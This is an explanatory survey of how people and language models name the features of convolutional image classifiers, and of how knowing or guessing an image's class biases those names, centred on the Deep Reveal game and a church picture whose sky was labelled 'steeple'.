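# Human-labelled explanations of image classifiers: how knowing or guessing the class distorts the names given to a network's features

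## How people are asked to name what a network responds to

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "church" or "golf ball". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which learn from example pictures and store what they learn as millions of numbers that no one can read as rules. One way to explain such a network's decision is to find the parts of the picture that its internal components respond to, show those parts to people, and ask for a word for each. These words form an explanation in ordinary language, such as that the network assigned the picture to "church" because of a steeple, a cross and a roof. A number beside each word shows how much it counted towards the decision.

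The numbers in such an explanation come from the network, but people choose the words and may draw on what they know about the subject of the picture. Someone who has worked out that the picture shows a church may write "steeple" for a patch that is mostly sky. The explanation then attributes that patch's effect on the network to a steeple. The researchers who reported this problem relied on a single example and did not count how often it happens, so most of what can be said about it is inferred from how the method works.

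### Feature maps, weights and heatmaps

A convolutional network processes a picture in layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of numbers learned in training. The network slides each filter across the layer's input, multiplies the filter's numbers by the values underneath, adds up the products and sets negative totals to zero (a step called ReLU). The output is a feature map, a grid of values that are high where the input matches the filter and low elsewhere. The next layer takes these maps as input, so its filters respond to combinations of earlier responses. Early filters mostly pick up edges and outlines. Later ones may respond to something like a dog's ear, but ordinary training does not force a filter to match anything people have a word for.

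The experiment described below uses a version of VGG-16, one of several networks of different depths that Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, followed by three layers that turn the last feature maps into one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Every filter covers three by three cells, and the number of filters per layer grows from 64 in the first block to 512 in the last two. Between blocks, the network halves the height and width of the maps, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is reduced to maps of 14 by 14 cells in block five.

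One cell of a 14 by 14 map corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and a heatmap colours that square. But pixels from a much larger area can influence the cell's value. For the first layer of block five, adding up the filter sizes layer by layer gives an area of 132 by 132 pixels, more than half the width of the picture. A strong response at a patch of sky can therefore depend on a building some distance away.

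A feature map shows where a filter responded. Whether the response mattered for the predicted class is a separate question, and it needs a separate number, the weight. The usual way to compute one is Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It starts from the gradient, which measures how much the score of a class would rise if one value in the feature map rose slightly. Averaging the gradient over all cells of the map gives the weight:

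$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $A^k$ is the feature map of filter $k$, $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, and $Z$ is the number of cells, 196 for a map of 14 by 14. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and drops whatever is negative:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

Stretching $L$ to the size of the picture and laying it over the picture in colour produces a heatmap. Warm colours mark the areas that raised the class's score. Dividing a prediction among features by their weights in this way is called feature attribution.

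### Why a heatmap leaves the naming to people

A heatmap shows which parts of an image mattered to a network and how much, but not what the network responded to there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. The heatmap falls on the eyes for all three faces in the example, but the paper's more detailed analysis finds different reasons for each estimate. It attributes the first face's placement in the 3 to 7 age group to large irises and round eyes, the second's in the 25 to 32 group to more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows, and the third's in the over-60 group to heavy wrinkles around the eyes, tear sacs and a large nose. In the paper's other example, a woodpecker called the Northern Flicker, the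 heatmap covers the bird's black eye and red stripe, and a viewer cannot tell from it whether colour or shape determined the classification.

Similarly, a filter with its strongest values on sky might respond to blue, to the absence of texture, or to a dark edge against a bright background. All three would produce high values in much the same area.

Achtibat and colleagues deal with this by showing, next to the heatmap, other pictures in which the same filter mattered most. If everything in those pictures is red, the filter probably has to do with red. This narrows the choice a lot, but somebody still has to look at the examples and find a word. The authors say that names such as "red spot" and "black eyes" rest on their subjective understanding of the pictures.

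One practical reason to ask people for words is that words can be counted across many images. Highlighted pixels only mean something within their own picture, as De Santis and Bianchi point out in *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach for Post-hoc Explainability of CNN-based Image Classification*, so a hundred heatmaps of churches do not add up to a statement about churches. Their work was a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano in the academic year 2021–2022, and it grew into the method that the rest of this section follows.

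### From hundreds of feature maps to a few cluster maps

*Interpretable Network Visualizations* (Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues, 2024), presented at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI, describes a method that explains one prediction at a time, layer by layer. For each layer, the method produces a few images of what the layer responded to, each with a weight and a set of names from a crowd of volunteers.

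The program first computes a Grad-CAM weight for every feature map in every layer under study, whereas the original method concentrates on the last convolutional layer. In the thesis, De Santis and Bianchi specify a variant that sets negative gradients to zero before averaging and ignores cells where the filter did not respond. The program rescales the weights so that they add up to one within each layer. It discards maps whose weight is zero or less, as well as those below 0.35% of the layer's total in block three and below 0.175% in blocks four and five. These cutoffs are slightly lower than an equal share for each filter, which would be 0.39% in block three, with its 256 filters, and 0.195% in the deeper blocks, with 512.

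Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these weights. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so where the score has levelled off, an important feature can have a gradient near zero. Its weight will then be too low, even if its name is perfectly accurate.

Hundreds of maps per layer are still too many for people to name, so the second step groups them. The program first rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, which removes differences in overall strength but keeps the pattern of where the filter responded. It compresses the maps to a few dimensions with principal component analysis and t-SNE, then applies hierarchical clustering, which starts with each map as its own group and repeatedly joins the most similar groups. For each picture and layer, the program tries between three and eight groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and best separated groups.

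Filters count as similar here if they are active in the same part of the picture. The clustering does not compare what they respond to, so it can group two filters that both respond just above a church roof, even if one responds to blue and the other to thin vertical lines. Such a group has no single correct name. The procedure allows these groups, but the paper does not report how mixed the groups are in practice.

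The third step merges each group into one image, a cluster map. It is the average of the group's feature maps, with heavier maps counting for more. For a group $C$:

$$w_C = \sum_{k \in C} w_k, \qquad A^C = \frac{1}{w_C} \sum_{k \in C} w_k A^k$$

Here $A^C$ is the cluster map, and its weight, $w_C$, is the sum of the weights in the group. Suppose a group has two feature maps with weights 0.03 and 0.01, and their values in some cell are 2 and 6. The cluster map has a weight of 0.04, and its value in that cell is (0.03 × 2 + 0.01 × 6) / 0.04 = 3. Multiplying the two gives 0.12, which is what the two feature maps contributed before they were merged. Because this holds in every cell, the cluster maps of a layer add up to the same heatmap as the feature maps that went into them.

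The last step removes any cluster map whose weight is below a third of the heaviest one's or below half the average, whichever limit is higher. For block5_conv1, the first layer in the fifth block, an average of 4.6 cluster maps per picture remained, made from 30.4% of the feature maps and holding 73.8% of the layer's weight. The layer has 512 feature maps, so about 156 were used, or about 34 per cluster map. One name therefore covers about 34 filters, and about a quarter of the layer's weight is in feature maps that nobody is asked to name.

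### The mask and the game

Bianchi and colleagues decided against showing annotators the whole picture with the cluster map laid over it in colour, because they expected people who could see the picture's subject to overlook the highlighted region. Their example is a patch of grass on a soccer field, which people might call "soccer field" when "grass" would be more exact. Bianchi and colleagues report no trial in which people named the unmasked pictures, so the size of this effect is unknown.

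Their remedy is to mask the picture. The program enlarges the cluster map to the size of the picture, shows only the pixels whose values are above a chosen percentile, and blurs the edge of the mask. In one of the thesis's illustrations, the annotator sees a dog's muzzle but not the rest of the dog.

The annotators then meet this fragment in a web game, *Deep Reveal*. A round goes as follows:

1. The player sees the masked picture and a list of classes, which the program draws at random from those the network knows.
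2. A player who cannot tell the class may uncover more of the picture, up to five times. Each step costs points. After the fifth the game offers the option of giving up.
3. Once the player has picked a class, the game asks which features helped with the guess. The player types the answer freely.

The answers to that last question become the names. (Bianchi and colleagues call them labels, a word that in machine learning also means the class of an image.)

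Several of the details are meant to prevent bias. The list of classes is random because players could have learned to recognise a pattern in a list based on, say, the classes the network found most likely. Players have no menu of features to choose from, since a menu might prompt them to report things they would not have seen unaided. The researchers use screening pictures in some rounds to filter out untrustworthy players, and a leaderboard to keep people trying.

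Bianchi and colleagues deliberately had players guess the class before naming anything. They wanted players to examine features in order to reach a class, which they regard as similar to what the network does, and to focus on the most diagnostic features, those that help to tell one class from the others. This order is in tension with the purpose of the mask. The mask hides the subject of the picture so that it cannot influence the name, but players have already committed to a class, right or wrong, by the time they type a word.

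The wording of the question matters too. A player who sees a patch of sky with the tip of a steeple at its edge, and guesses "church" from the tip, should answer "steeple". That answer truthfully reports what helped the player guess, but the pipeline treats it as a description of the patch, which it describes poorly.

Uncovering more of the picture creates another problem, because a player who needed three steps to recognise the church may name something outside the region highlighted at the start. The later scoring of names deducts a little for each step but does not discard such answers. Bianchi and colleagues also observed, without giving figures, that players asked for slightly less help on cluster maps with higher weights, so the extra uncovering happened somewhat more often on maps with lower weights.

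### The experiment

Bianchi and colleagues trained their VGG-16 on Imagenette, a subset of the large image collection ImageNet with ten classes: cassette player, chainsaw, church, English springer (a dog), French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball, parachute and tench (a fish). Judging by this list, the classes are easy to tell apart, and a player choosing from a handful of them can often guess correctly from little evidence. The paper does not report how often players guessed correctly.

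The researchers took five pictures from each class, 50 in all, and used only pictures that the network had classified correctly. Because the predicted class and the true class are always the same, the names cannot show which one players would follow if they differed. Bianchi and colleagues leave misclassified pictures to future work.

De Santis and Bianchi analysed the last nine convolutional layers, which are all those in blocks three, four and five. This produced 1,954 cluster maps, or about 39 per picture. The players were 210 people from various cultural backgrounds, most of them students of computer engineering. The paper reports 9,968 answers, spread evenly over the maps, which is about five per map and 47 per player. With so few answers per map, a mistake shared by two players could easily become the most common answer.

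Players could answer in Italian or English. The program translated Italian answers with DeepL, an online translation service, and supplied the class the player had guessed as context. This could help with ambiguous words such as "Esso", which is Italian for "it" but in a description of a gas pump means the oil company. The guessed class could therefore also influence the wording a second time, after the player had finished.

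In questionnaires, the players rated *Deep Reveal* 80.9 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, which counts as good to excellent. The game scored 38.1 out of 100 on a standard measure of workload, where lower is better, and Bianchi and colleagues consider this somewhat high. Many players complained that some pictures were far harder than others. The researchers attributed this to cluster maps that fall on regions that give little clue to the class. Sky over a church would be an example, and it might even suggest a parachute, one of the ten classes. Other players said they could recognise a feature but did not know the word for it.

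### The church whose sky became a steeple

The paper's main illustration is a picture of a church. Its explanation shows the cluster maps layer by layer, each with its weight and its three highest-scoring names. The leading features are "steeple", "cross" and "roof", with "steeple" the most important. The emphasis on them grows in the deeper layers. Bianchi and colleagues consider this expected, since these features best distinguish a church.

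They then note an exception in their own figure, where the second cluster map in the layer block5_conv1 focuses more on sky than on "steeple" or "cross". They give this as an example of a general limitation, which is that names may be imprecise because they come from people trying to guess the class, especially when the highlighted feature does little to distinguish one class from another.

They do not report how many of the 1,954 cluster maps have names that fit the highlighted region badly, or how many players wrote "steeple" for this one. No second group of people named the same region without guessing a class first. They noticed the mismatch by eye, comparing one cluster map with its names, and the cause they give for it is their interpretation.

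This interpretation is plausible, since the game asks players for whatever helped them guess, but they could have written "steeple" for other reasons. They may have uncovered more of the picture first. Part of the steeple may also have been inside the highlighted region from the start, which the phrase "more than" leaves open. A third possibility is that the filters responded to the sky because a steeple stood against it, since each cell in this layer takes input from a patch of 132 by 132 pixels. In that case, "steeple" would be wrong about the region but closer than "sky" to what drove the network. The example doesn't show which of these happened.

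De Santis and Bianchi report from the same collection of names that players sometimes named surroundings as well as the main object, such as trees in a picture of a chainsaw and a golf club beside a golf ball. The names can evidently include background cues, meaning parts of the scene outside the main object that the network may use. It is less certain whether the network used the trees and golf clubs. The thesis calls for better ways of validating the names, because a feature that lets people classify a picture may not be one the network uses.

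## How knowing or guessing the class changes the name

An annotator may be told the class of a picture in the instructions, recognise it from the main object if that is in view, or guess it from a fragment. "Class knowledge" here covers all three, even when the guess is wrong. There are several ways it could have led players to write "steeple" for the sky in the church picture, and these need different remedies.

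### Misreading, looking elsewhere and answering another question

The players may have been unable to tell what the highlighted region showed. A pale, blurred patch with a vertical edge might be sky next to a chimney, or the side of a steeple in haze. A player who believes the picture shows a church has a reason to choose the steeple. This error occurs only when the region is unclear, so a sharper picture, or more pictures of whatever the network responds to, should make it rarer.

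An annotator can also misname a clear region by looking at something outside it. Bianchi and colleagues used the mask to try to prevent this "soccer field" problem. The name is not exactly false, since the grass is part of a soccer field, but if the filters respond to grass on any lawn, the name associates them too closely with a sport. A reader of the explanation would not expect the same filters to matter for a picture of a dog in a garden.

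Or a player may recognise the patch as sky and still write "steeple", as an honest answer to the question of what helped with the guess. Asking "What does this region show?" might change that answer, but a sharper picture or a mask that leaves the tip of the steeple visible would not.

Telling these possibilities apart would take experiments that vary what annotators know and what the question asks for.

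### How far a class can shift the reading of an unclear region

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives an idea of how large the effect on an unclear region could be:

$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{region}, \text{class}) \propto P(\text{region} \mid \text{name}) \, P(\text{name} \mid \text{class})$$

The left side is the probability of a name for an annotator who has seen the region and knows the class. The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the chance that a thing with this name would look like the region. The second is the prior, how often the annotator expects a highlighted region in a picture of this class to show such a thing. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probability of each candidate name is the product of its two factors divided by the sum of these products over all candidate names.

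The formula assumes that the class affects what the annotator expects to find, but not how a given thing looks. This assumption is reasonable for sky, which looks much the same over a church and a golf course, but less reasonable for a roof.

The following example uses invented numbers and considers only two candidates, "sky" and "steeple". Their priors add up to less than one because the rest belongs to things the example leaves out.

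| What the annotator believes | Name | Likelihood | Prior | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the class | sky | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 96% |
| Nothing about the class | steeple | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 4% |
| The picture shows a church | sky | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 38% |
| The picture shows a church | steeple | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 62% |

Both annotators look at the same patch, which resembles sky two and a half times as much as it resembles a steeple. The difference comes entirely from the prior for "steeple", which is forty times higher for a church. For an annotator who believes the image shows a church, "sky" becomes the more probable name only if the patch looks more than four times as much like sky as like a steeple. A clear region can easily meet that condition. If the likelihood for "steeple" were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the probability of "steeple" would be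 about 7% even given "church".

An uncertain guess has much of the same effect. Suppose the annotator thinks there is a 50% chance that the class is "church", and otherwise uses the general prior. The prior for "steeple" is then halfway between 0.01 and 0.40, and its posterior probability is 45%.

The formula gives a degree of belief in each name, but it doesn't determine which name an annotator will type. If people always wrote the more probable name, everyone who was sure of the church would write "steeple" and everyone without a class would write "sky". If they wrote each name as often as its probability suggests, "steeple" would come from 62% of those sure of the church and 4% of those without a class. The formula also describes careful reasoning, which volunteers in a web game may not bother with.

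If steeples really are four times as common as sky among the highlighted regions of church pictures, an annotator who knows the class is right to shift towards "steeple" and will be correct more often than one who doesn't know it. But annotators base their prior on what churches look like, while the regions were selected by a network that may rely on sky far more than anyone expects. Suppose that sky makes up 30% of the highlighted regions in church pictures and steeples 20%. The products are then 0.15 and 0.04, and the probability of "steeple" should be 21%, not 62%. An annotator who reasons from ordinary knowledge of churches will therefore make the network's cues seem closer to a person's than they are. This matters most when the network uses a background cue, which is one of the things that explanations are supposed to find.

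### What a mask leaves in place

Even if nobody tells annotators the class and a mask hides the subject, they can still guess the class from what remains, as *Deep Reveal* requires. Forcing a guess can make things worse, because annotators may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the game offers only "church" and "parachute", and the player considers them equally likely at first. The numbers for the church are those in the table, while for the parachute the prior is 0.20 for sky and zero for a steeple. The church then gets 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.08) = 0.065, and the parachute gets 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.20) = 0.05. "Church" is the better guess, at 57%, and "steeple" accounts for 0.04 of the 0.115 total, or 35%.

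A player who now assumes the image shows a church will raise their estimate for "steeple" to 62%, as in the table. The patch's slight resemblance to a steeple supported "church", which then supported "steeple". A player who chose "parachute" would make the opposite mistake and rule out a steeple even if one was there.

Masks can also make a region harder to recognise, because the surroundings that distract an annotator often help identify it. A plain blue patch could be sky, water or a painted wall until the horizon is visible. Hiding the surroundings makes annotators less likely to name the image's subject by accident, but a guessed class has the most influence when the region is unclear. Showing more of the picture makes the region easier to recognise but also brings the distraction back.

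### Measurements of how people judge explanations

The closest experiments with people measured their belief in explanations and did not ask them to name a network's features. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) ran 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They tested four kinds of visual explanation. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the picture to patches from the training pictures.

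In one task, participants saw a prediction and its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on bird pictures, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. With the other three methods, they accepted between 53.6% and 62.8% of the incorrect bird predictions. For everyday objects from ImageNet, they accepted 55.2% of the incorrect predictions with Grad-CAM and 64.4% with BagNet.

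People evidently tend to accept an answer that comes with a highlighted region. An annotator who has just guessed "church" is in a similar position, since they already have an answer in mind and a region that might support it. This is only an analogy, however. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the predicted classes so that people couldn't pick the right answer from the name and ignore the explanation. They also chose bird species that few participants would know. Their figures therefore measure trust in a prediction, not how knowing the class affects the words someone chooses.

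Another comparison by Kim and colleagues is more relevant here. Participants saw four predictions for one ImageNet picture, each with its heatmap, and had to find the correct one, once without being given the picture's true class and once with it. For pictures that the network had classified correctly, giving the class lowered average accuracy from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. For misclassified pictures, accuracy fell from 30.0% to 27.2% with Grad-CAM and rose from 26.0% to 27.2% with BagNet. When participants had to say which class the network had predicted, accuracy was between zero and four percentage points lower with the true class.

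Kim and colleagues suggest that people who know the class may favour heatmaps that cover the object neatly, although neat coverage does not necessarily mean the prediction is correct. This would fit the worry that annotators may look at the subject instead of the region. The evidence is weak, though, because scores differed so much between participants that, with 50 people per version, gaps of four points or less could easily be chance.

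### Why annotators sometimes need the class

Hiding the class can also make names too vague to be useful. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of this. It introduced Barlow, a method for finding out when a classifier fails. Workers saw the pictures in which a feature of the network responded most strongly, the same pictures with heatmaps, and versions that a program had altered to strengthen the response. The paper's description of the page mentions no class name, although the pictures were not masked. For 1,200 of these displays, 312 workers gave 5,971 answers, each with a description of up to three words and a longer one of up to fifteen.

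Workers' short descriptions of a feature that matters for the class "greenhouse" agreed fairly well: "plant" twice, "colorful flowers", "leafy greens" and "bunch of plants". They described a feature connected with a garden spider as "branching forms", "shoes", "body of creature", "exotic arachnid" and "black color", and one connected with scuba divers as "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". All three features come from a list of those that workers had found *easy* to describe. Agreement was higher when the pictures contained few objects and these stood out.

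A worker who knew that the pictures showed divers might have named the feature "diving mask" or "air hose". Either name would be more useful than "monkey-like" if it was right. But knowing the class could also have led the worker to write "diving mask" for a feature that responds to any dark rectangle. Singla and colleagues did not run a version with class names, so the workers' answers do not show which effect is larger.

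Some of the odder answers may have come from the altered pictures workers were shown. For the classes shark and pole, workers described features as "psychedelic colors" and "rainbow hued circle", which sound more like the alterations than like a shark or a pole. If the alterations did prompt these answers, a name may not describe what the network responds to even when the class is hidden.

The displays in this study had one clear advantage over a single masked picture: they showed several examples. In one case, the strongest pictures all contained sky, water and ground, and the heatmaps pointed to the ground. Under Bayes' rule, the likelihoods from independent pictures multiply. If each picture looks two and a half times as much like sky as like a steeple, the probability of "steeple" falls from 62% with one picture to about 4% with five, even for someone who is sure the class is church.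 But five photographs of churches against the sky are not independent, because each has a steeple next to the sky, so the fifth adds little to the first.

For some questions, an annotator has to know the class. Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient ImageNet*, wanted to find out which of a network's features belong to the object itself and which merely tend to appear with it. Fingers are part of a hand but not of a band aid, so nobody can answer this for fingers without knowing which object is meant. Workers therefore saw two panels:

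- The feature panel held the five pictures with the strongest response among those that the network assigned to the class, with heatmaps and altered versions.
- The class panel held the names of the object, a broader category, a definition, links to Wikipedia and three example pictures.

Workers decided whether the highlighted part belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave their reasons. Five workers judged each of 1,160 features, with five features for each of 232 classes. A majority placed 160 of the features, about 14%, outside the main object. These included fingers for "band aid", food for "plate" and flowers for "butterfly".

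People who know the class can still report its surroundings, at least when the form offers "background" and "separate objects" as answers. *Deep Reveal* does not offer these answers. The class panel may still have led some workers to choose "main object", which would make the 14% figure too low. Singla and Feizi could hardly have tested this by leaving out the class, because the question makes no sense without it.

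Knowing the class also helped the participants in the 2020 study by Singla and colleagues. Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft looked at features together with the classes they mattered for. One concluded that a feature was a "hair detector" and should play no part in recognising seat belts. This person still saw hair despite knowing the class, and would have had no reason to object without knowing it.

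In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) gave annotators the whole picture and a map of the pixels that mattered for the prediction. Annotators drew boxes around what they recognised in the highlighted areas and wrote a word for each thing and its properties, such as "cross" and "blue" for the sign on an ambulance. The task description does not mention telling them the class, but anyone who could see the ambulance could easily guess it. Unlike in *Deep Reveal*, annotators had to say what those areas showed.

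Background names did appear in one test, which used a network that Balayn and colleagues had trained further on lobsters, great white sharks and tench, three classes photographed in very different settings. They measured how strongly each name was associated with a predicted class on a scale from 0 to 1. "Grass" scored 0.58, "trees" 0.47 and "plate" 0.35.

Seeing the subject may still do harm. In the main experiments the researchers named the features themselves, for 300 pictures per task, and they had retrained the network because they expected that to make it use backgrounds. They were probably expecting "grass" much more than a player who has just guessed "tench" would be. Such knowledge can correct for the habit of naming objects, but it can also lead people to see backgrounds that the network didn't use.

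Their list also includes "tench body" at 0.90 and "lobster claw" at 0.83. An annotator who did not know the class would presumably have written "fish body" and "claw". When the name includes the class, a close connection between the name and the class is partly due to the wording, since nobody would write "tench body" for a region in a picture of a shark.

### Language models as annotators

Researchers now often use language models to name features, and many of these models accept images as well as text. Boredom and the chance to earn points don't affect a language model as they can a human labeller, but its training text includes a lot about classes such as churches. Whether the class influences the model's names depends largely on what the prompt contains.

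Some methods start from the class name. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) gives GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the name of a class and prompts it for exactly 25 phrases of two or three words for things one might see in pictures of that class. The prompt allows settings as well as parts and textures, but forbids the class name. The phrases left after some filtering are the only names available for that class. If none of the phrases for "church" covers the sky, even a region that shows only sky cannot be named as sky.

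*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that such descriptions may contribute little. It tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, on ImageNet. CLIP classified 55.3% of the pictures correctly from class names alone, and 59.5% when each class name came with descriptions that a language model had written for it. With the descriptions alone, accuracy fell to 15.5%. The descriptions can also make classification harder. In the paper's example, a language model given the name "strawberry" writes "red" and "ripe", which both count against every strawberry in a collection of black-and-white sketches.

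The paper raises two other possible causes of the drop to 15.5%. CLIP may be poor at judging a property without a class name beside it, or the descriptions may be too few and too general. The sketches are stronger evidence, since "red" is plainly wrong for them and comes only from the class name.

Adding a picture changes the words a model uses even if it can identify the class either way. *Visual Input and Its Framing Affect Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions* (2026) compared descriptions from text alone with descriptions from text and a picture, using only pictures whose subject the models had recognised. With the picture, physical terms rose from 16.7% to 32.8% of the most frequent terms for animal breeds, and the share of sensory terms for food fell from 83.6% to 73.2%. So a description from the class name alone is a poor substitute for a description of the picture,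 and an even poorer one for a description of a highlighted region within it.

The class can also influence the results after features are named, when a program marks which pictures contain each feature. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined this in concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named features and then use them to predict the class. An earlier method of this type assigns each feature to certain classes and looks for it only in pictures of those classes. De Santis and colleagues replaced its feature names with nonsense such as "bird pizza" and trained a model with it to tell 200 bird species apart. The model was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network while using only one or two features per decision.

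If "bird pizza" can only be present in pictures of one species, a model that learns to detect it has learned to detect the species. When the program looked for every feature in all the pictures, accuracy dropped substantially for both nonsense and real names. The experiment involved no people, and it concerns the marking of pictures more than the choice of names. But it means a set of names can predict the class very well without describing anything in the picture, so good predictions don't prove that annotators named the right things.

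De Santis and colleagues' own method takes its features from inside the network. It gets the candidates from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's output so that only a few values are active at a time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then names each candidate from ten pictures that produce a strong response, with the important regions highlighted, and ten that produce none. Half of the second ten are random, and the other half are the pictures most similar to the first ten. GPT-4.1 may not use class names and has to try again if it does.

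The pictures without a response guard against a guessed class better than the ban on class names does. "Steeple" is not a class name, so it is allowed under the ban. But if the pictures without a response include churches with steeples against dark hills, "steeple" no longer fits, whatever the model has guessed about the class.

GPT-4.1 still made errors, such as giving puzzling skin-tone names to some features of a network trained on photographs of skin lesions. De Santis and colleagues think that the highlighting had slightly changed the look of the skin around the lesion and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the change. They treat each name as a hypothesis and have GPT-4.1 check up to about 1,000 pictures per name, spread evenly over the classes, for the named thing.

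GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels of bird features in 65.9% of cases when it had only the feature's name, and in 69.5% when it also saw 25 examples. Showing it one picture at a time instead of a grid of 25 raised agreement to 74.0%. The human labels contain many errors, so these figures are better evidence of the value of examples than of how good the model is.

In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) keep the class out of the naming by splitting the work into two steps. They use the method of Achtibat and colleagues to find the filters that mattered for a prediction, and other pictures in which each filter mattered most. GPT-4o first names what each filter's pictures have in common, without seeing the picture being explained or its predicted class. It can still guess what the example pictures show, but that helps little when they come from different classes. One filter's examples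 included cassette tapes and birdhouses, and GPT-4o called the common pattern "circular holes or openings with a distinct rim".

In the second step, GPT-4o receives this name, the original picture, the highlighted region, the predicted class and the network's confidence, and explains how they fit together, so the class can again influence the explanation. For example, GPT-4o had described one filter as responding to "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", such as matchsticks. That filter was also important for a picture of a cheeseburger, where it responded to the French fries. In the second step, GPT-4o correctly identified the fries and added that fries often accompany cheeseburgers, which supposedly strengthened the prediction. The network may have learned this association, or it may have responded to parallel sticks of any kind. The procedure does not test which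 is true.

The instructions for this step also tell GPT-4o to prefer the usual connection between camels and sand to a weak visual resemblance, so if a filter is named "sand" and the picture shows a camel on grass, GPT-4o should report that the network recognised sand. This could fairly describe what the network has learned, but it adds something to the explanation that is not in the picture. The first name remains available as a separate text, so a reader can still compare "wooden cylindrical objects" with "French fries".

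Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the explanations of eight pictures. The volunteers agreed in 78% of cases that the name described a common pattern in the example pictures, in 61% that the description identified the highlighted areas of the original picture, and in 65% that the explanation was useful for understanding the prediction. But they had all seen the predicted class before they rated anything. Someone who knows that the answer is "cheeseburger" is likely to find a mention of French fries reasonable, even though the filter also responds to matchsticks.

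## Why objects are named more often than sky, grass and other backgrounds

People who describe a picture leave out much of what they see in it, whether or not they know its class. An annotator may recognise a patch of sky and still not think it worth writing down. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with pairs of photographs. People mention a bicycle in one picture but not in another. They call a Vespa scooter yellow but don't mention the colour of a bunch of bananas, since bananas are usually yellow. An annotator who writes only "steeple" therefore hasn't ruled out that the region also shows sky.

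### Separating what is there from what people mention

Misra and colleagues wanted to train a network to recognise the contents of pictures from captions and tags, which are plentiful but incomplete. A network that learns from them directly also learns the omissions. They therefore split the prediction for each word into two parts:

$$P(\text{mention} \mid \text{image}) = \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}} P(\text{mention} \mid z, \text{image}) \, P(z \mid \text{image})$$

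Here $z$ is 1 if the thing is present and 0 if it is absent. The last factor is the probability of each case, and the factor before it is the probability that a person mentions the thing in that case. Adding the two products gives the overall probability of a mention.

The captions record only what people mentioned, so the network has to infer what is present. Misra and colleagues first trained it on the assumption that people mention everything present and nothing else. After two passes through the training pictures, they let it learn the exceptions.

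The method was tested on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with five captions each. COCO also records which pictures contain each of 73 kinds of object. People mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared, and for many kinds the objects they left out were mostly small or medium-sized. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the network's estimates of which objects were present scored 66.8. An ordinary network trained on the same captions scored 63.7, and one trained on the true contents of the pictures scored 76.3. The method therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between training on captions and training on the true contents.

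Most of the improvement came from letting the chance of a mention vary with the picture. In predicting 1,000 common caption words, the ordinary network scored 34.0. Adding a fixed omission rate for each word raised the score to 34.3, while letting that rate depend on the picture raised it to 36.3. The network learned, for example, that people are more likely to mention a fence between a bear and a person than a fence at a soccer game. If the chance of mentioning sky also depends on the picture, no single factor will correct every explanation that omits it.

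All 73 kinds are objects, so the one-half figure is not an estimate for sky or grass. The formula applies to anything, including a highlighted region. For a region, "present" means that the thing is inside it, and a mention of something absent can be either a misreading or a name taken from elsewhere in the picture. The next example uses invented numbers for a region that is mostly sky and may include the tip of a steeple.

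| Name | Chance that it is present | Chance of a mention if present | Chance of a mention if absent | Overall chance of a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sky | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 19% |
| steeple | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 28% |

For the steeple, the sum is 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.275. Annotators mention the steeple more often than the sky, although the sky is more than three times as likely to be there. The two chances don't have to add up to 100%, because an annotator can write both words or neither.

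The example also shows that a missing word can be weak evidence that the thing is absent. If an annotator does not write "sky", the probability that the region shows sky falls only from 95% to 94%, whereas leaving out "steeple" lowers the probability of a steeple from 30% to 8%. It would therefore be a mistake to treat an explanation without "sky" as evidence that the network ignored the sky, even if every annotator had looked carefully.

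### Objects and scenery in captions

*COCO-Stuff* (Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2016) compared the share of a picture that scenery covers with how often people mention it in captions. The paper distinguishes things, such as cars, which have a characteristic shape and distinct parts, from stuff, such as grass, which is shapeless and remains grass when divided. Annotators marked 91 kinds of stuff in all 164,000 COCO pictures, which already had outlines for 80 kinds of things. A program picked out the nouns in the captions, and the researchers sorted the 600 most frequent ones by hand into things and stuff, ignoring words such as "view" and "day" that do not refer to anything physical.

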